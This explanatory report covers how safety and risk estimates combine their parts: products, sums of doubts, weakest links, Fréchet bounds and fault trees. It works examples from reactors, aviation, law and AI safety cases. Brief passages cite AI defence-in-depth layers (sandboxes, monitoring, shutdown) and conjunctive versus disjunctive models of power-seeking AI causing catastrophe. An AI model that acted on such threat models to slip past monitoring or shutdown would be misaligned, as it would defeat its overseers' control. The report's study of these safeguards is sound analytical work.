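# Products, minimums, sums and fault trees: how the parts of a safety or risk estimate are combined

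## What is a safety decomposition, and how are its parts combined?

A safety decomposition splits one claim about safety or risk into smaller claims or events and gives a rule for combining them. People use decompositions because the large question is usually too hard to answer directly. An engineer estimating how likely a reactor is to overheat has few such accidents to count, but may have good records on pumps and valves. A forecaster estimating how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe has no earlier cases. Either can judge each part separately and then combine the judgments.

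Analysts commonly combine the parts of a safety estimate in one of four ways. The product rule multiplies the probabilities of the parts. The weakest-link rule gives the whole the value of its worst part. The sum rule adds the probabilities. A fault tree is a diagram that traces an accident back to its causes, and it can use both multiplication and addition. Two analysts who agree about every part can still reach very different totals, mostly because the rules are based on different assumptions about whether the parts fail together.

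### Safety cases and top events

Many decompositions form part of a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's glossary entry *Safety Case* defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Car makers, healthcare bodies and the builders of high-rise housing adopted it later. AI developers' interest dates mostly from 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. OpenAI went further in September 2026, saying in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). It also conceded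 that safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power are still an aspiration.

The statement at the head of a safety case is its top claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, worked with the top claim that deploying a certain AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Lower down in the same argument is a narrower claim, that the developer needs at most seven days to detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline. Three smaller claims support it:

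- monitoring detects every novel attack within one day;
- staff update the safety case within five days of the detection;
- the developer takes the system offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

One, five and one make seven, so the larger claim holds if all three of the smaller ones do.

Risk analysts often begin from the accident instead, and call it the top event. For a commuter due at work by nine, the top event is arriving late. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) recommends starting from failure partly because people find it easier to agree on. They may disagree about whether a fast new aircraft with disappointing range is a success, but nobody disputes that a crash is a failure. The handbook also warns that analysts get the top event wrong surprisingly often because they never check it with the decision-maker,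 so the rest of the analysis addresses the wrong question.

### AND joints and OR joints

Below the top event or top claim, the parts combine at joints. At an AND joint, the result happens only if all the parts happen. For example, a woman is locked out of her house only if she has lost her key and the neighbour who keeps the spare is away. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of an electrical supply fed by two fuel cells and a battery, which fails only if all three fail.

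Defence in depth is the use of several safeguards that are each meant to hold if the others fail. It is an attempt to connect the safeguards' failures to an accident through an AND joint. OpenAI uses the phrase in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) for a combination of work on the model's alignment, sandboxes (closed computing environments that confine the model), safeguards that block harmful output or actions, and monitoring. On the simplest reading of such a design, serious harm occurs only if every layer fails.

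At an OR joint, any one part is enough to produce the result. A doorbell stays silent if the switch makes no contact, the battery is low, a wire is broken or the clapper is stuck. Each part added to an OR joint is another way for the result to happen, rather than another condition it must meet, as at an AND joint.

### Conditional probability and dependence

The conditional probability of an event is its probability given that something else has happened. The neighbour with the spare key may be away on 10% of days over the whole year but 50% of days in August. If the woman loses her key in August, the probability that the neighbour is away is 50%.

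Conditional probabilities give a rule for AND joints that is always correct:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

A third event adds the factor P(C given A and B), and so on. Stamatelatos and colleagues apply this to accident sequences, such as a fire that becomes a catastrophe because the systems meant to contain it fail. The analyst needs the probability that the first system fails given the fire, and the probability that the second fails given the fire and the first failure. A sprinkler's failure rate under ordinary conditions may be a poor estimate of either probability.

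Two events are independent when learning that one happened does not change the probability of the other, as with a coin toss and tomorrow's weather. P(B given A) then equals P(B), so the probability that both happen is P(A) times P(B). People who multiply the parts of a safety estimate without checking how the parts affect each other are assuming that the parts are independent.

Events are positively dependent when they happen together more often than they would if they were independent. For example, when one house loses power, the house next door often does too, because one cable supplies both. Engineers call such failures correlated.

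Eastern Air Lines Flight 855 is a well-known case of engine failures with a common cause. The aircraft, a three-engine Lockheed L-1011, left Miami for Nassau on 5 May 1983 with 172 people on board. According to *Eastern Airlines Inc. Lockheed L-1011, N334EA*, a page by the NTSB, the American accident investigators, the crew shut down one engine after a low oil pressure warning and turned back. On the way, the same warning came on for the other two engines, which then stopped within five minutes of each other. The crew restarted the first engine and landed at Miami. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *From the Top*, someone had left the oil seals out of the chip detectors, the devices that catch metal particles in an engine's oil. Multiplying three small engine-failure rates would have put the chance of these events at practically nothing, but given the missing seals, the second and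 third failures were unsurprising.

Dependence between the parts of a safety case tends to be harder to see. Barrett and colleagues point out that their three claims about detecting an attack, updating the safety case and switching the system off may all depend on the same budget and the same team. If that team is short of staff, all three become doubtful.

### Three parts, each with a 10% chance of failing

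From here on, this report uses the example of a system with three parts, each with a 10% chance of failing. In the second half of the table, the parts are three sub-claims that a safety claim requires, each held with 90% confidence.

| What is wanted | Rule | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident that needs all three failures | Product, assuming independence | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.1% |
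| Chance of an accident that needs any one failure | Product of the successes, assuming independence | 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) | 27.1% |
| Chance of an accident that needs any one failure | Sum | 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 | 30% |
| Confidence in a claim that needs all three sub-claims | Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) | 70% |
| Confidence in a claim that needs all three sub-claims | Product, assuming independence | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 72.9% |
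| Confidence in a claim that needs all three sub-claims | Weakest link | lowest of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 90% |

The 0.1% figure depends heavily on the parts failing independently. If one failure raises the chance of a second to 50%, and two failures raise the chance of the third to 80%, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 4%. This is forty times as high as under independence, even though each part still fails 10% of the time.

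The gap between 27.1% and 30% arises because addition counts a system once for each part that fails. In a thousand such systems with independent parts, each part fails in 100, which makes 300 failures. But 243 systems have exactly one failure, 27 have two and one has all three, so only 271 systems have any failure. The difference shrinks quickly as the parts become more reliable. With a 1% chance of failure for each part, the two methods give 2.97% and 3%. Stamatelatos and colleagues offer this as another reason to calculate with failures, since most failure probabilities in engineering are small enough for such shortcuts.

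The doubt in a claim is one minus the confidence held in it, so each sub-claim here has a doubt of 10%. The sum of doubts rule subtracts all of these doubts from certainty, which gives 70%. Barrett and colleagues derive both this rule and the product rule for AI safety cases, but they mistakenly write that the sum is exact if the doubts are independent. In the table, independent doubts of 10% combine to 27.1%. The sum is exact only if no two sub-claims can be false together. Otherwise it overstates the doubt, so 70% is a cautious figure however the sub-claims depend on each other. The weakest-link figure of 90% is the highest confidence the safety claim can have, and it is right only if the sub-claims are always all true or all false.

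Given the same evidence, a regulator who asks for 80% confidence would accept the claim under the weakest-link rule and reject it under the other two.

### From conditions for disaster to conditions for safety

Denying a claim turns AND into OR. If someone says that the door is locked and the windows are shut and the alarm is on, a single open window makes the statement false. In symbols:

not (A and B and C) = (not A) or (not B) or (not C)

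Likewise, denying that at least one of three things happened means saying that none of them did. Logicians call these two equivalences De Morgan's laws. Barrett and colleagues use the first law to reach the sum of doubts. A claim that needs all its sub-claims is false if any one of them is false, so the doubts combine at an OR joint and the analyst can add them. Fault-tree analysts can convert a whole fault tree in the same way, and they call the result a success tree.

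If a disaster requires all of several steps, it is avoided when any one of them doesn't happen. An analyst who switches from estimating risk to estimating safety therefore has to change the rule for combining the steps as well as the percentages. Suppose an accident needs three independent steps, each with a 10% chance. The risk is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, so the chance of safety is 99.9%. Multiplying the three 90% chances that a step doesn't happen gives 72.9%, which is the chance that none of the steps happens. Reporting that figure as the chance of safety would raise the estimated risk from 0.1% to 27.1%, a factor of 271.

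Counting failures and counting successes give the same number if the parts are combined correctly. Stamatelatos and colleagues work through an example with two valves, side by side in a pipe, that must operate in two phases. At least one valve has to open in each phase, and both have to be closed at the end of it. Each valve has a 1 in 10,000 chance of not opening and a 2 in 10,000 chance of not closing. Counting failures is quicker. The operation fails if either valve stays open in either phase, which gives four chances of 2 in 10,000, or 8 in 10,000 altogether. Both valves sticking shut in the same phase is too rare to matter. Counting successes requires finding three separate paths through the two phases and adding their probabilities. The total is 99.92%, which leaves the same 8 in 10,000 chance of failure.

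The same situation can therefore appear as a short list of conditions for disaster or as a short list of conditions for safety. Estimates of the risk from AI come in both styles. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, contrasts two of them. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out six conditions that must all be true for power-seeking AI systems to cause an existential catastrophe, so safety in his model requires only one of them to be false. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described several conditions, any of which could bring about catastrophe, so safety in his model requires all of them to be false. Restating either model in terms of safety does not produce the other, because Carlsmith joins the conditions for catastrophe with AND, while Soares joins them with OR.

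Pure AND and pure OR joints are both simplifications. As the EA Forum page notes, a real disaster may happen if A and B are both true or if C is. With the three independent parts from the table, an accident that needs either the first two failures together or the third one alone has a probability of 1 − (0.99 × 0.9), or 10.9%, compared with 0.1% for a pure AND joint and 27.1% for a pure OR joint.

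All four ways of combining parts are in practical use. Assurance 2.0, the method for building safety cases that Barrett and colleagues applied to AI, offers both the product and the sum of doubts. Security ratings often take the minimum, on the reasoning that an attacker will pick the least defended way in. Reactor studies use fault trees. The American nuclear industry turned to probabilistic assessment after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its *Fault Tree Handbook* in 1981, after a review group had urged it to use fault trees more widely. Stamatelatos and colleagues recount that NASA avoided numerical risk analysis until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, because an early calculation for the Apollo programme had given an unacceptably low chance of bringing astronauts back from the moon. Forecasters of AI risk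 mostly multiply probabilities along a chain of conditions, as Carlsmith did, though some, like Soares, argue from a list of separate dangers.

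## What does each rule assume about dependence?

A combining rule has to assume something about dependence, because the probabilities of the parts alone do not determine the probability of the whole. How much the assumption matters depends on the limits that probability theory sets when nothing is known about dependence.

### Limits that hold under any dependence

Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, explains these limits with a matchbox. The box is one unit long, and two matches, 0.9 and 0.8 long, lie lengthwise in it. Each match stands for the probability of a claim, and their overlap stands for the probability that both claims are true. The matches measure 1.7 end to end, so they must overlap by at least 0.7 to fit in the box. They can't overlap by more than 0.8, the length of the shorter match. So if two claims have probabilities of 90% and 80%, the probability that both are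 true is between 70% and 80%, however the claims depend on each other.

For any two events with probabilities a and b, the limits are as follows, where "max" means the larger of two numbers and "min" the smaller:

- P(A and B) lies between max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b).
- P(A or B) lies between max(a, b) and min(1, a + b).

The proof takes four steps.

1. Whenever A and B both happen, A happens, and so does B. P(A and B) therefore can't exceed either a or b.
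2. Whenever A happens, at least one of the two happens, and the same goes for B. P(A or B) is therefore at least as large as the larger of a and b.
3. Adding a and b counts the cases where both happen twice, so P(A or B) = a + b − P(A and B). The subtracted term can't be negative, so P(A or B) is at most a + b. It also can't exceed 1.
4. Rearranging gives P(A and B) = a + b − P(A or B). Since P(A or B) is at most 1, P(A and B) is at least a + b − 1. It also can't fall below 0.

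Mathematicians call these limits the Fréchet bounds, after Maurice Fréchet, who derived them in 1935. George Boole had already given limits for "A and B" in 1854. No one can tighten the Fréchet bounds without knowing something about dependence, because each limit is the exact probability for some arrangement of the events. With three events, the lower limit for "all happen" becomes a + b + c − 2, and the upper limit for "at least one happens" becomes a + b + c.

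When the events are rare, the limits are proportionally much wider at an AND joint than at an OR joint. Suppose two failures have probabilities of 2 and 3 in a million. The chance that at least one occurs is between 3 and 5 in a million, so adding the probabilities overstates it by at most two-thirds. In general, adding n failure probabilities overstates the chance of at least one failure by at most a factor of n. The chance that both occur is between zero and 2 in a million. Multiplying the probabilities gives 6 in a trillion, and the true figure could be more than 300,000 times as high.

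### Three rules for one conjunction

For a safety claim that needs all its sub-claims, the sum of doubts gives the lower Fréchet bound, the product gives the value under independence, and the weakest link gives the upper bound. With two sub-claims of probability a and b, the sum of doubts is 1 − (1 − a) − (1 − b) = a + b − 1, the product is a × b, and the weakest link is min(a, b). For Edgington's two claims, the sum of doubts is 70%, the product is 72% and the weakest link is 80%, so the product is close to the lower bound.

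For two claims, the sum of doubts is exact when the cases where each claim is false overlap as little as possible. The weakest link is exact when the more doubtful claim is false in every case where the less doubtful one is.

The rules' results differ more as the number of sub-claims grows. The table shows the confidence in a safety claim under each rule when every sub-claim is 99% probable.

| Number of sub-claims | Sum of doubts (lower bound) | Product (independence) | Weakest link (upper bound) |
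|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 97.0% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 90.4% | 99% |
| 50 | 50% | 60.5% | 99% |
| 100 | 0% | 36.6% | 99% |

The choice of rule makes little difference when there are only three such sub-claims. But with a hundred, an analyst can infer almost nothing about the whole from the confidence in each sub-claim without also knowing how the errors depend on one another.

### Adams's theorem

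The lower bound also applies to arguments in general. An argument is valid if its conclusion can't be false when its premises are all true. The philosopher Ernest Adams defined the uncertainty of a proposition as the probability that it is false, which safety analysts call doubt. In 1965 he published a proof that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. Patrick Suppes published another proof in 1966.

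The result follows from the bounds. The conclusion is true whenever all the premises are, so it is at least as probable as their conjunction, and the doubt in a conjunction is at most the sum of the separate doubts. In Edgington's example, a student reads on a notice board that either Dullard or Bright will give the logic lecture. He then meets Bright hurrying away to an appointment and infers that Dullard will lecture. If he is 99% sure of the notice and 99% sure that Bright isn't lecturing, he should be at least 98% sure of his conclusion.

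Adding the premises' uncertainties gives an upper limit on the conclusion's uncertainty only if the argument is valid. Suppose Mary has a 90% chance of outscoring John in a test, and John has an 80% chance of outscoring Sue. Mary's chance of outscoring Sue is then at least 70%. Edgington points out that the same figures for tennis matches would set no lower limit on Mary's chance of beating Sue, because Mary can beat John and John can beat Sue while Sue beats Mary.

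A safety case has the same difficulty if its sub-claims support the claim above them without guaranteeing it. If the sub-claims are certain and the claim above them still has a 5% chance of being false, the doubts add up to zero but the true doubt is 5%. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) is therefore mistaken in calling the sum of doubts sound for such steps. Elsewhere, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a side claim for whatever the step is missing, which solves the problem if the analyst also counts the doubt in the side claim.

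The theorem gives a maximum, which the doubt about the conclusion can reach if the argument needs every premise. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, refined the theorem for arguments that don't need every premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), the refined theorem gives each premise a weight: 1 if it is indispensable, 0 if it is irrelevant, and 1/2 if it has one possible substitute.

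Suppose a system is safe if its monitoring works and at least one of its two off-switches works, and that each of the three has a 10% chance of failing. The plain sum of doubts is 30%. The refined theorem gives 10% + 5% + 5%, or 20%. If the failures are independent, the doubt is 10.9%.

Adams and Levine also consider three premises, each with a doubt of 10%, and the conclusion that at least two of them are true. In a thousand such cases there are 300 false premises. The conclusion is false only if at least two premises are false, which can happen in at most 150 cases, or 15%. If the premises are independent, the conclusion is false in 2.8% of cases. Adams and Levine treat the difference as a measure of how far the conclusion depends on an unstated assumption of independence. They insist that this assumption is empirical, so it needs its own evidence even in an argument that looks like pure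 logic.

### The chain rule and a shared condition

The chain rule, P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B), is always correct for AND joints. It follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(B given A) is P(A and B) divided by P(A), and P(C given A and B) is P(A and B and C) divided by P(A and B). Multiplying the three terms cancels the denominators and leaves P(A and B and C). The events don't have to be independent, and they can come in any order.

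A product of probabilities is therefore wrong only when its inputs are wrong, as when the analyst uses P(B) instead of P(B given A), or P(C) instead of P(C given A and B). Critics of forecasts that multiply the probabilities of the steps to an AI catastrophe often say the forecasts make this kind of mistake.

A shared condition can make the conditional numbers very different from the unconditional ones. Suppose that the three parts with a 10% chance of failing are pumps that have to start in an emergency. One emergency in ten comes in freezing weather, when each pump has a 55% chance of failing to start. In milder weather the chance is 5%. Each pump still fails 10% of the time overall, because 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.1. Suppose also that the pumps fail independently of each other once the weather is given. Then:

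- The chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.55³ + 0.9 × 0.05³, or about 1.7%. Under full independence it was 0.1%.
- The chance that none fails is 0.1 × 0.45³ + 0.9 × 0.95³, or about 78.1%. The chance that at least one fails is therefore 21.9%, compared with 27.1% under full independence.

The chain rule gives the same answer and shows where the extra risk comes from. The first pump has a 10% chance of failing. If it fails, the chance that the weather is freezing rises from 10% to 55%, which puts the second pump's chance of failing at 32.5%. After two failures the weather is almost certainly freezing, and the third pump has a 51.5% chance of failing. The product 0.1 × 0.325 × 0.515 is about 1.7%. The first failure can make the second more likely without causing it, because it is evidence of a condition that affects both pumps.

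An engineer who tests each pump separately throughout the year will find a failure rate of 10% for each and see no sign that the failures are dependent. She has to record the weather or look at how often the pumps fail together to detect the dependence.

### Which way dependence moves the answer

Positive dependence makes it more likely that all the parts fail and less likely that at least one does, because the same number of failures is concentrated on fewer occasions. In a thousand emergencies, the three pumps fail 300 times in total, whether or not they tend to fail together. The table shows how many of those emergencies would end in an accident, depending on how many pumps must fail to cause one.

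| Failures needed | Fewest possible | Independent | Shared weather | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 100 | 271 | 219 | 300 |
| At least two | 0 | 28 | 64 | 150 |
| All three | 0 | 1 | 17 | 100 |

The more failures an accident requires, the more its estimated probability depends on assuming that the failures are independent. Suppose there are three possible failures, each with a probability of 0.1. If any one of them is enough to cause the accident, the probability under worst-case dependence is about a tenth higher than under independence, but if all three are needed, it is a hundred times as high.

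With two parts, P(A or B) = a + b − P(A and B), so any increase in the chance that both fail reduces the chance that at least one fails by the same amount. With three or more parts, the rule holds if a shared condition makes every part more likely to fail, as the cold does. Positive dependence between each pair isn't enough. For example, three parts could each fail 10% of the time, and each pair could fail together 2% of the time, twice the rate under independence, without all three ever failing at once.

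Negative dependence usually has the opposite effects. If a lone night guard spends half his time at the front door and half at the back, each door is unwatched half the time. Multiplying would give a quarter of the night with both doors unwatched, but this never happens because he is always at one of them. The probability that at least one door is unwatched at any given moment is 100%, compared with 75% under independence.

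The same dependence can therefore make the product rule optimistic or cautious. Multiplying the failure rates of layered safeguards underestimates the risk if the layers share a weakness, and multiplying confidence in the sub-claims of a safety case underestimates the overall confidence if the sub-claims tend to be true or false together. If the three 90% sub-claims depend on each other as the pumps do, the chance that all are true is 78.1%, rather than the 72.9% given by the product rule.

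The comparison holds the confidence in each sub-claim at 90%, so it doesn't show that a shared weakness helps a safety case. A reviewer who learns that the team behind all three of Barrett and colleagues' claims is understaffed should lower all three figures before combining them.

### The weakest-link principle in philosophy

People who compare an argument to a chain may mean that it is no stronger than its weakest premise, which is true under any dependence because it is the upper Fréchet bound. Bloomfield and Rushby call confidence a "weakest link" phenomenon in roughly this sense, though they recommend the product for independent sub-claims. The comparison may instead mean that an argument is exactly as strong as its weakest premise, so that an argument with a hundred equally strong premises is as strong as an argument with one of them.

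The philosopher John Pollock defended the stronger principle in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (2001), which describes a reasoning system for artificial agents that have to withdraw conclusions when new information arrives. He held that a valid argument gives its conclusion the lowest degree of justification among its premises, unless there are arguments on the other side. He argued that multiplying the premises' probabilities would make long arguments useless. A hundred independent premises, each with a probability of 0.99, have a joint probability of only 0.37, yet an engineer building a bridge doesn't hesitate to calculate the size of a girder from a hundred independent measurements. Pollock concluded that degrees of justification don't behave like probabilities.

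Two well-known puzzles count against the weakest-link principle. The first is the lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket is 99.9999% certain to lose. Under the principle, the conclusion that every ticket will lose would be just as well supported, but it is certainly false. Summing the doubts gives the right answer. No two tickets can both win, so the million doubts never overlap, and they add up to exactly 100%.

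The second puzzle is the preface paradox. An author believes every statement in her book, but she also believes that the book contains a mistake. This seems sensible, and probability explains why. Each statement can be very probable even though it is improbable that all of them are true. Edgington uses both puzzles to argue that belief has to come in degrees. She says that combining two well-supported beliefs adds little uncertainty, but the uncertainty grows as more beliefs are combined.

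Pollock had an answer to the lottery paradox. The reasoner knows that some ticket will win. From this and her belief that all the other tickets will lose, she can argue that ticket 1 will win. This argument is as strong as her argument that ticket 1 will lose, so the two cancel out. The same happens for every ticket, so she never concludes that they will all lose.

This answer relies on her knowing for certain that one of the million beliefs is false. If each of the engineer's hundred measurements is independently 99% likely to be right, there is a 63% chance that at least one is wrong. But she can't be certain that any of them is, so Pollock's principle would let her be 99% confident that all hundred are right.

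A better explanation for her willingness to build the bridge is that engineers allow a margin, so the girder can tolerate a few small measurement errors. Adams and Levine describe a similar case, a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 say they are Democrats. It would be rash to conclude that exactly 629 are Democrats, but reasonable to conclude that at least 600 are. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, about six of the 629 will be wrong on average, and the second conclusion is safe unless at least 30 are. The chance of this is at most 21% however the errors are related, and practically zero if they are independent. The conclusion can therefore be secure even though it is very unlikely that every answer is right.

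Spohn, in *A Brief Comparison of Pollock's Defeasible Reasoning and Ranking Functions*, also makes a more general objection, that Pollock's theory can't supply a theoretical justification for its basic rules of inference. A measure of strength that isn't a probability can follow the weakest-link rule without contradiction, but a regulator can't compare it with a requirement such as "at least 80% likely to be safe".

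### Legal proof and the conjunction problem

Lawyers have a version of this dispute. In most civil cases, the plaintiff has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. The claim usually has several elements, such as that the defendant was careless, that the carelessness caused an injury and that the injury did damage. Schwartz and Sober (2017), in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings*, consider a plaintiff who proves each of three elements to a probability of 0.6. Each element is more likely true than not, but if the elements are independent, the probability of the whole claim is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216. It is unclear whether the plaintiff should win.

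In *The Probable and the Provable*, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen (1977) thought the fault lay in applying ordinary probability to trials. He imagined a rodeo with 1,000 people in the seats, of whom only 499 had paid. There were no tickets and no witnesses. The probability that any given spectator got in without paying is 0.501, so the organisers could apparently win a case against every spectator, including the 499 who had paid. Cohen took this to show that each side in a trial is trying to build the stronger case, rather than sharing out a fixed quantity of probability. For proof in this sense, he rejected multiplying probabilities altogether.

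Schwartz and Sober also discuss a proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Clermont, who would take the minimum. If fault is 60% certain and causation is 70% certain, he regards the case as 60% proven. He borrows the rule from fuzzy logic, a theory of matters of degree, such as how close a badly drawn ring is to being a circle. In one of his examples, a man is 60% likely to have committed an act that was 70% blameworthy, and Clermont puts the man's legal fault at 60%. Schwartz and Sober reply that he has treated 70% blameworthy as blameworthy enough, and so rounded it up to 1. Multiplying 0.6 by 1 also gives 60%, so the example gives no reason to abandon the product.

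As their own solution, they argue that the plaintiff must prove each element and also show that the whole claim is more likely true than not, and that most American jury instructions are compatible with this. The standard is demanding, because with four independent elements the plaintiff would have to prove them to an average probability of about 84%.

Schwartz and Sober add that the elements of a real claim are seldom independent, so the jury should multiply conditional probabilities, which are often much higher than the unconditional ones. Suppose carelessness is 60% likely, causation is 80% likely given carelessness, and damage is 90% likely given both. The whole claim is then 43% likely, about twice the 22% that three independent elements at 60% each would give, though the plaintiff still loses. If three elements are each 60% likely, the probability of the whole claim can be anywhere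 from zero to 60%, depending on how the elements are related. The minimum rule always gives the top of that range.

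## How does a fault tree combine its parts?

A fault tree can multiply probabilities at one gate and add them at the next, so it can describe accidents that involve both AND and OR combinations of failures. Analysts seldom calculate gate by gate, because the same failure may appear in several places in the tree. They first reduce the tree to a list of the combinations of failures that would cause the accident, then calculate from the list. Fault tree analysis dates from 1961, when engineers used it to study a missile launch control system (Jahanian, *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, 2025).

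### Drawing the tree

The analyst starts from the top event and asks what could directly cause it. She draws those causes underneath and connects them to the event with an AND or OR gate. She then asks the same question about each cause, and continues down to the basic events, which she doesn't break down further. She usually stops at parts for which she can find failure data.

The handbook of the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, distinguishes the two gates by meaning as well as arithmetic. The events under an OR gate are more specific versions of the event above it. For example, "the valve is closed" may mean that the valve has jammed, or that someone closed it by mistake or for a test. The events under an AND gate together cause the event above it. An analyst who draws a spark under an OR gate for "fire" has probably forgotten an AND gate, since a spark also needs fuel to start a fire.

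The handbook also has a "No Miracles" rule. If a part would spread a fault by working normally, the analyst must assume that it works normally and can't count on a lucky breakdown to stop the accident.

The finished tree determines the cut sets, which are the sets of basic failures that together cause the top event. A cut set is minimal if no smaller selection of its failures would cause that event.

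### Two pumps and one power supply

Suppose two pumps cool a reactor, and either of them can do it alone. Both run on the same power supply. Each pump has a 10% chance of breaking down, the supply has a 10% chance of failing, and the three failures are independent. The tree looks like this:

- Neither pump delivers water (AND gate)
  - Pump 1 delivers no water (OR gate)
    - Pump 1 breaks down
    - The power supply fails
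  - Pump 2 delivers no water (OR gate)
    - Pump 2 breaks down
    - The power supply fails

An analyst who works upward through the tree as drawn gives each pump a 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19%, chance of delivering no water, then multiplies 19% by 19% to get a 3.6% chance that both deliver none. That is too low, because the power supply fails 10% of the time and its failure stops both pumps. The figure would be correct if each pump had its own supply.

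Boolean algebra, the algebra of AND and OR, removes the repetition. Let S be the failure of the supply, and P1 and P2 the breakdowns of the pumps. The top event is (P1 or S) and (P2 or S).

1. Multiplying out the brackets gives four combinations: P1 and P2, P1 and S, S and P2, S and S.
2. "S and S" is the same as S.
3. S is enough for the accident by itself, so "P1 and S" and "S and P2" add nothing, and the analyst can cross them out.
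4. This leaves S or (P1 and P2).

The minimal cut sets are therefore the supply alone and the two pumps together. Their probabilities are 10% and 1%, and they occur together 0.1% of the time, so the chance of the accident is 10% + 1% − 0.1% = 10.9%. This is three times the figure from the tree as drawn, and the ratio grows as the parts become more reliable. If each part has a 0.1% chance of failing, the tree as drawn gives 4 in a million, but the correct figure is about 1 in 1,000, or 250 times as high.

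Analysts may draw the same system differently, but equivalent trees always have the same minimal cut sets. The list of these sets is useful even before anyone adds numbers. A cut set with only one member, like the power supply here, is a single failure that can cause the accident. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend looking for these first when deciding what to improve.

### Event trees

An event tree runs in the opposite direction from a fault tree, starting from an initiating event, such as a burst pipe, and following what happens next. It branches at each safety system according to whether the system works or fails. The analyst multiplies the conditional probabilities along each path, as in the chain rule, and adds the probabilities of the paths that end in an accident. The addition is exact because no two paths can both happen.

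For the pumps, she could first ask whether the power supply works. It fails 10% of the time, and that alone causes the accident. Another 0.9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1), the power supply works but both pumps break down. The total chance of an accident is again 10.9%.

She could also leave out the power supply and ask only whether each pump delivers water. Pump 1 fails to deliver 19% of the time. When it does, a power failure is a likely explanation, so the chance that pump 2 also fails to deliver rises to 57%. The chance that both fail to deliver is 19% times 57%, or 10.9%. Using 19% for both pumps would again give 3.6%. The NRC handbook mentions an extreme case, the sprays that cool the building around a reactor. If their injection phase fails, the later recirculation phase necessarily fails too, so the conditional probability of the second failure is 100%.

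Reactor studies usually combine event trees with fault trees. An event tree gives the order in which the plant needs its safety systems, and each system has its own fault tree. If two systems share a part, multiplying their fault trees' results along a path through the event tree wrongly treats their failures as independent. Andrews and Dunnett (2000), in *Event-Tree Analysis Using Binary Decision Diagrams*, demonstrated the shortcomings of the traditional calculation on a very simple system.

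One solution is to join the fault trees along a path into a single large tree and reduce it to cut sets. Another is to give shared systems, such as power supplies, their own branches in a large event tree. Epstein and Wakefield (2011) write in *What's Wrong with the Fault-Tree Linking Approach for Complex PRA Models?* that the choice between them depends mainly on which method a plant's first analysts used, or on cost.

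### Three ways to add up the cut sets

Any one minimal cut set is enough to cause the accident, so the cut sets are joined by OR. Inclusion–exclusion combines their probabilities exactly. The analyst adds the probabilities of the individual cut sets, subtracts the probability that each pair occurs together, adds back the probability that each group of three occurs together, and so on.

Suppose a system has three independent parts, each with a 10% chance of failing, and breaks down if any two of them fail. Each pair of parts is a minimal cut set with a probability of 1%, and the three cut sets add up to 3%. Any two cut sets occur together only if all three parts fail, which has a probability of 0.1%. The analyst subtracts this for each of the three pairs of cut sets, or 0.3% in total. She then adds back the 0.1% probability that all three cut sets occur together. The system's probability of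 failure is 2.8%.

With 20 cut sets, the full calculation has more than a million terms, and real trees can have far more cut sets than that. The NRC handbook mentions a tree with 299 basic events and over 64 million of them. Analysts therefore use two shortcuts:

- The rare-event sum adds the probabilities of the cut sets and ignores the overlaps. In the example it gives 3%.
- The minimal-cut upper bound combines the cut sets as if they were independent. In the example it gives 1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99), or 2.97%.

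If the basic failures are independent, the upper bound is at least as high as the exact figure, and the sum is at least as high as the upper bound. The upper bound is exact when no part belongs to more than one cut set, as with the pumps and their power supply. When cut sets share parts, they are positively dependent, so the bound is too high.

According to the NRC handbook, the sum is generally within 10% of the right answer if the chance of the top event is below 10%. This is true when the cut sets share no parts, but the error can exceed 10% when they do. Epstein and Rauzy, in *Can We Trust PSA?*, describe a system that breaks down if any three of its six parts fail. If each part has a 10% chance of failing, the sum is 2% and the exact figure is 1.585%, so the sum is 26% too high. The table extends their example to other failure rates.

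| Chance that each part fails | Exact | Minimal-cut upper bound | Rare-event sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00196% | 0.00200% | 0.00200% |
| 10% | 1.585% | 1.98% | 2% |
| 30% | 25.6% | 42.2% | 54% |
| 50% | 65.6% | 93.1% | 250% |

A sum of 250% is obviously wrong. The upper bound's error is harder to notice because it never exceeds 100%.

Both shortcuts can also give wrong answers if a part contributes to the accident by working correctly. Jahanian considers a gas pipe with a valve that closes after a leak. If the valve stays open, gas escapes and may ignite. If it closes, pressure builds up behind it and may burst the pipe, unless a relief valve opens. Jahanian gives each of the four failures a probability of 5%. The exact chance of an explosion is then 0.25%, and the "upper bound" is slightly lower. The difference is tiny in this example, but it shows that the formula can underestimate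 the risk.

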